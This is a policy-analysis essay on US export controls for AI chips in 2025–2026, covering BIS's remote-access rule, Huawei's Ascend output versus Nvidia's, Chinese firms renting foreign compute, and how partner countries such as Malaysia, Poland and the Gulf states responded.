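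Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and, in BIS's words, "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". In May 2025, BIS had condemned the Diffusion Rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries to the second tier, but it now appears willing to downgrade countries when it thinks their conduct warrants it.

### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

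When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy, had ordered and written it. This surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

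It is strange for BIS to point out that others wrote the rule, since BIS has to interpret it, issue the licences and punish violations. It may have been giving credit or keeping its distance. The disclaimer suggests that the pressure for the rule came from outside the Commerce Department, whose secretary had argued for selling more chips to China. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also defended the H20 sales, so this was not simply a victory for hawks over officials who favoured chip sales.

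Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia only days before, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal may explain why the rule came out that week, but it can hardly explain why the rule was written. A 132-page export regulation takes more than a few days to draft, and both Wiley and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it long-awaited.

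John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, welcomed the rule as an important step that would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That was literally true, since the administration had approved only the older H200. Gayed saw the rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. Both have a point, because Moolenaar was considering how the rule treated China, while Gayed was considering almost every other country.

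Morrison Foerster expected the rule to have major implications for many industries, and advised companies to consider objecting to the threshold and to the way BIS adds up linked data centres. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, without asking for comments first. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to a think tank cited by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. But BIS also used it for the Diffusion Rule and then gave most exporters four months to comply, so we can infer little from the procedure about whether officials thought time was short or what anyone expected from AI.

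### What the rule assumes about AI

BIS's shift between May 2025 and November 2026 is the best evidence for this reading. In May 2025, a company needed a licence to help train a Chinese model only if it knew about a military or weapons use. By November 2026, it needed one to give any Chinese company more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power for almost anything except recommendations. BIS now treats Chinese AI development on a fairly modest scale as a security problem, whether the developer makes weapons or chatbots. This is close to the Biden officials' view that general AI capability is what matters.

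BIS also wrote openly that it wanted to "undermine the ability" of companies from these countries to train advanced models with American chips. It would not have chosen those words if it thought computing power was just another export, or if its main goal was to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

BIS gave less dramatic reasons for wanting this. It wrote that advanced models can support military and intelligence work, for example through more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It also called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the same chips. The table compares what BIS did with what one might expect under each possible motive.

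| Motive | What one would expect | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI may be close | A forecast, a threshold related to the largest training runs, and controls on model weights | Gave no forecast in the summary or background, set the threshold far lower, and removed the controls on weights |
| Military use | A list of military harms, and leniency towards harmless uses | Listed the harms and exempted recommender systems |
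| Closing a gap | The same companies and chips as in the existing controls | Used the same test of where a company has its headquarters as in 2023 |

The best explanation is that BIS wanted to close a gap, which it thought worth closing because of military use. Neither motive requires a view on when decisive AI will arrive.

The missing forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, however. In January 2025, BIS predicted that the next generation of models would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. By November 2026 that generation existed, and officials who believed the critical window had already opened could describe the danger as current instead of predicting it.

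But the critical-window argument also needs the premise that a lead at this time would bring large or lasting advantages. In the summary and background, BIS argues only that a hostile state could do harm with advanced AI, which is a reason to deny it computing power for as long as it stays hostile. The Biden officials had at least written a schedule into the Diffusion Rule's company limits, but the threshold of 12 million TPP is fixed. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach it, and BIS has not tied it to any stage in the development of AI.

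The premise that chips largely determine who leads survives much better, since the rule would be almost pointless without it. So does the premise that restrictions can work in time. Controls on chip-making equipment take years to reduce the number of chips in China, whereas a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in an afternoon. For someone who expected decisive AI in 2027, restricting remote access would be one of the few export controls that could still make much difference.

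Its effect will depend on the licences. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, but it still presumes denial for chips that ByteDance would own in Malaysia, so on paper ByteDance has a better chance of renting chips there. If officials approve most applications, they will mainly learn which Chinese companies rent chips and where. Refusing most of them would deprive Chinese developers of computing power that they could legally rent throughout the Biden administration.

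## Where the readings part and what the evidence shows

The three readings are claims about what American officials believed. Facts about chips can show which policies are likely to work, but they cannot settle what officials believed. If the critical-window argument is wrong, the United States can sell to almost anyone at whatever pace suits its companies. If the inverted argument is right, it should sell quickly, before Chinese products catch up. If the original argument still holds for rivals, it should deny China computing power and can restrict everyone else less.

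Supporters of these policies disagreed about how many chips Huawei could make, whether customers would stay, who would end up using exported chips, and how partner countries would respond. By December 2026 there was some evidence on each question.

### Whether Huawei can supply buyers abroad

Howard Lutnick and David Sacks defended chip sales to China in July 2025 by saying that Chinese companies could build their own chips and that Huawei might soon compete worldwide. Supporters of export controls thought Huawei would make far too few chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

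The Commerce Department's own estimate supported the second group. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He put the figure "at or below 200,000" and expected most or all of the chips to go to Chinese companies, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Less than five weeks later, his boss, Lutnick, said the Chinese were "more than capable" of building their own chips.

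By December the White House had a more impressive picture of Huawei. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's NVL72 and found that it performed as well. CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips, while the NVL72 links 72 of Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of work on paper. By its figures, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is worth 0.76 H100s and a Blackwell chip about 2.5:

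CloudMatrix: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100-equivalents

NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100-equivalents

The White House comparison is therefore plausible, but Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as the American one. If Kessler's estimate was right, Huawei could have built about 520 of these systems in 2025 for all its customers in China and abroad. Both could be right, because Kessler was counting chips while the White House was comparing systems.

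Kessler's number now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, though many contained foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* noted that the 200,000 figure left out a reserve. Kessler may have been estimating what Huawei could newly manufacture, which would explain much of the difference.

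For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, against 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are better:

Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Epoch AI's range puts Huawei's output at no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations still seems to have exaggerated, since a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Epoch AI does not expect an increase close to that size. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei about four years behind until 2030 in both chip quality and total computing power produced.

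Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, which is half the H100's and lower than that of its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor smaller because SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, would produce too many defective large ones.

Memory limits Huawei's output even more. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips made in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile runs out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind most AI chips need, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

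These numbers come from models of Huawei's supply chain, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied an actual data centre, using satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

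Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide partly because the chips can't be identified from the site's cooling towers. The estimate is also not a fully independent check, because it uses Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

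Foreign buyers have received very little from Huawei so far. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East* reported that in 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but that interest was limited and nobody had completed a deal. The Exchange Asia described talks with Malaysia over about 3,000 chips as unresolved and talks with Saudi Arabia as more advanced. In June 2026 Huawei was still only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

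In September, Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C chip for a national AI cloud costing about $494 million but had not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Two weeks later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put aside its plans to roll out AI chips abroad.

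Huawei has since found a way to serve foreigners without sending them chips. On 30 November it began selling them access to clusters of Ascend 950s over the internet, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The first cluster of Ascend 950DTs meant for foreign customers is in a city on China's southern coast and cost about $150 million, according to a Russian summary of Hong Kong reporting, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for each of these chips. Even if the whole budget went on chips:

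$150 million ÷ $20,000 = 7,500 chips, or about 3,750 H100-equivalents

The Diffusion Rule would have let Poland buy 13 times as much by default. The service may suit a start-up that wants cheap computing, but not a government like Malaysia's that wants to keep its data in the country.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best 950 chip moves about as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Memory bandwidth matters more than raw computing power for some uses of a finished model, so price may not be what holds Huawei back, and it could win some contracts if it had the chips. It could also divert chips from Chinese customers to win a few politically important customers abroad, since a government cloud may need only a few thousand chips.

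The question will be settled if Huawei delivers tens of thousands of Ascend chips outside China while Chinese buyers are still short of them. Until then, the evidence favours restricting sales to China over hurrying to sell there. It also strengthens the premise of the critical-window argument that had looked weakest, that restrictions work quickly enough. The controls on chips and chipmaking machines that began in 2022 are an important reason why Huawei is so far behind in 2026, before many forecasters expect decisive AI.

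### Whether buyers become dependent

Lutnick thought Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology if they could buy enough of it. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to buy from Nvidia while also building up Huawei.

The early evidence supported Lutnick. In *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

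DeepSeek then moved quickly to support Huawei's chips. On 29 September 2025 it released a model that supported CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, from the first day, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, ran on Huawei's Ascend 950. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then approached Huawei for more chips, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). In December, about 14 months after the first release with CANN support, DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

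Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that a team led by Huawei has used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's largest model, which means refining it after the long initial training run. A thousand chips is a small fraction of what the initial run would need.

Switching also reduces performance. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C ran models at roughly 60 percent of the speed of an H100, according to Tom's Hardware, although on paper it has 76 percent of the H100's computing power. That suggests a loss of about a fifth relative to its specifications, some of it probably due to less mature software.

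So CUDA slowed DeepSeek down, but only by a year or two. Other customers may be less able or less willing to leave CUDA, because DeepSeek has unusually good engineers and could not count on a supply of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's experience shows that a developer can leave under pressure, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have left without that pressure.

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that some Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips in late 2026, but their government would not approve the imports. Lutnick may therefore have judged the companies correctly but not their government. Engineers' reluctance to rewrite code gives Washington no leverage if officials in Beijing can order their companies to do it.

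The argument is stronger for partner countries. No government is telling an Indian cloud company with years of CUDA code to switch to Huawei, and Huawei has few chips to offer, so the company will probably keep buying from Nvidia for some time. But a company that depends on American chips can still use Chinese models. DeepSeek posted the weights of its September 2025 model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so anyone can download and run them on Nvidia hardware.

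Chinese models are also cheap. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) generated by V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $25 and OpenAI $30, according to Fortune (2026). An application that generates a billion tokens a month would cost $3,480 with DeepSeek and at least $25,000 with either American company. The American models may be worth the difference for difficult work, but a hospital summarising appointment notes might not need them. DeepSeek expected to cut its price further as Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips.

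Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a possible shift towards an AI ecosystem centred on China, as efficient open models spread and begin to run on Chinese chips. For now, though, many of those models can spread using American chips.

The best evidence will come from customers outside China who can buy chips from both the United States and China. They will need to replace their first chips after several years, and their next orders will show how much their existing software affects their choice of supplier. It would also help to know how many buyers of the American export packages choose American models when they could take only the chips.

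The existing evidence counts against the inverted argument as a reason to sell to China. It moderately supports the argument in partner countries if the United States sells cloud services, models and applications along with the chips.

### Who uses exported chips

Sacks played down the risk of diversion from friendly countries, while the Carnegie Endowment's analysts expected smugglers to move from one country to another.

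Chinese companies could get a great deal of computing power without stealing anything, though much of the disagreement was about theft. In 2026 they had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The forecast was for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out in October and so did not account for the remote-access restrictions BIS announced in November.

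The table compares this with other amounts of computing power. The comparison is rough because some amounts are totals at one time and others are a year's production.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's first 950DT cluster for foreign customers | At most 3,750 |
| Diffusion Rule's default limit for a second-tier country, 2025–27 | 49,900 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 |
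| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, autumn 2026 | 600,000 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Foreign computing power available to Chinese companies, 2026 | 1 million |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

Chinese companies thus had access to more computing power abroad than Huawei could produce in a year. A customer in Shenzhen can log in to use chips in a foreign data centre, and before November 2026 the operator often had no legal duty to refuse. Sacks could be right that nobody will carry racks of chips out of an American company's data centre in Riyadh, but physical security does not prevent this remote use.

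The Diffusion Rule might have indirectly reduced how many chips Chinese companies could rent abroad. A million H100s would fill the default limits of 20 second-tier countries, so if many of the data centres serving Chinese companies were in such countries, they would have had fewer chips to rent out. But the rule also gave approved companies their own allocations, and it did little to stop them from serving Chinese customers.

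Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and smugglers also deal in parts such as memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs made in 2026 will use smuggled memory, and that another 430,000 older 910Cs will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. It does not expect smuggling to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output that year would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

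ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the American government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless operators have to check who their customers are. Legis1 reported that at a House hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler called the BIS enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for an extra $215 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) noted that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country when it named five with a high risk of diversion in November.

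That article also linked the timing of the rule to the controversy over Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore. Megaspeed is under investigation but is only suspected of involvement in export rule violations, and BIS did not mention the company as a reason for the new restrictions.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November and, citing information from the government, said his return posed no national security risk.

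On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, Mollman and Feldman reported, though lawmakers intend to keep investigating. A smuggler can buy from a distributor or a second owner, so smuggling alone does not show that the manufacturer took part.

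Two kinds of information would largely settle how well the controls work. Inspectors could measure smuggling by comparing the chips Nvidia has sold to a data centre with the chips they find there. The customer checks and monthly reports that BIS now requires should reveal more about renting, if operators answer honestly and BIS has enough staff to read the reports.

Present evidence favours controlling who uses the chips, which is roughly what BIS began to do in November. The third reading emphasises this kind of restriction, but such controls are useful for military reasons even if decisive AI is a long way off. They also address Sacks's complaint about treating friendly countries as a risk, because a Saudi hospital and a Chinese developer can rent chips in the same building under different rules.

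### What partner countries did

BIS said in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries. If the tiers were a serious obstacle, partners should have bought more American technology and invested more in the United States after BIS dropped the rule. The rule's defenders thought its limits were too generous to have much effect and that a better list of close allies would repair most of the damage to relations.

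The Gulf agreements are the most impressive purchases, but they came too early to be a response to the rescission. Trump announced them the same week, so officials must have negotiated them while the rule was in place. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also needed licences before and after the rescission.

The first approved purchases might have been possible under the old rule too. In November 2025 Commerce authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Using the CH++ estimate of about 48,000 TPP per chip, and the Diffusion Rule's limit for an approved national company in early 2026:

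G42's authorisation: 35,000 × 48,000 = 1,680 million TPP

Company limit: 120,000 × 15,825 = 1,899 million TPP

G42 would have needed BIS's approval as a national validated end user, which it might not have received. Its reported share of the larger plan was 100,000 chips a year, or 4,800 million TPP. At that rate, it would have reached its 2027 limit of 5,064 million TPP in little more than a year. Dropping the limits matters for the Emirates if those later deliveries happen.

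The Emirates' promise to finance data centres in the United States will bring investment if they keep it, but Washington obtained the promise while it controlled their access to chips. A country that could buy chips freely would have had less reason to make it. The agreement is therefore better evidence for bargaining over export licences than for removing the licence requirement.

Poland, Switzerland and India gained more from the rescission, because they could again buy chips without a licence. Poland had expected to use less than a tenth of its limit in 2025, so the change can hardly have increased its purchases that year. But it did make planning easier, since a Swiss university deciding what to buy in 2029 no longer has to guess how many chips Washington will allow it. BIS prolonged the uncertainty, however, by leaving the rule formally in place for 18 months.

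Malaysia's case tests the claim that access to American chips keeps countries away from Huawei. When Malaysia was considering Huawei's chips in September 2026, BIS had not enforced the tiers for 16 months and had not yet announced the new licence requirement for Malaysia. Dropping the tiers was therefore not enough to end Malaysia's interest in Huawei. According to Wang, the project was meant to keep national data under domestic control. Nvidia's chips could also have done that, so Malaysia may have wanted a second supplier, a lower price or a better bargaining position.

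The licence requirement in BIS's November rule has made the Malaysian case harder to interpret. If Malaysia now chooses Huawei, opponents of the rule can blame the requirement, but Malaysia was already interested in Huawei before the rule. If it chooses Nvidia, the reason may be that Huawei has no chips to spare.

The export programme cannot yet provide much evidence either, because Commerce named the first packages only in mid-November.

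The effect on diplomatic relations is even harder to isolate because the same governments were also dealing with American tariffs and with threats over their own exports to China. A Polish minister, for example, might be pleased about the chips but annoyed about another American policy.

A fairer test would compare orders from countries whose access changed, such as Poland, Switzerland and India, with orders from countries whose access stayed almost the same, such as Germany and Japan. If the first group's orders grew faster after May 2025, the rescission probably helped. The evidence would be stronger if a country in that group passed 790 million TPP before the end of 2027, because the old rule might have stopped it. India is the best country to check, because the Carnegie analysts thought it would reach the limit quickly.

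Until then, the evidence favours a shorter, better-chosen list of restricted countries over either keeping the original tiers or lifting limits generally. BIS could have moved Poland and Switzerland into the first tier in 2025 and kept negotiating with the Gulf states. Someone could support that policy whether they expected AI to become decisive in 2027 or in 2050.
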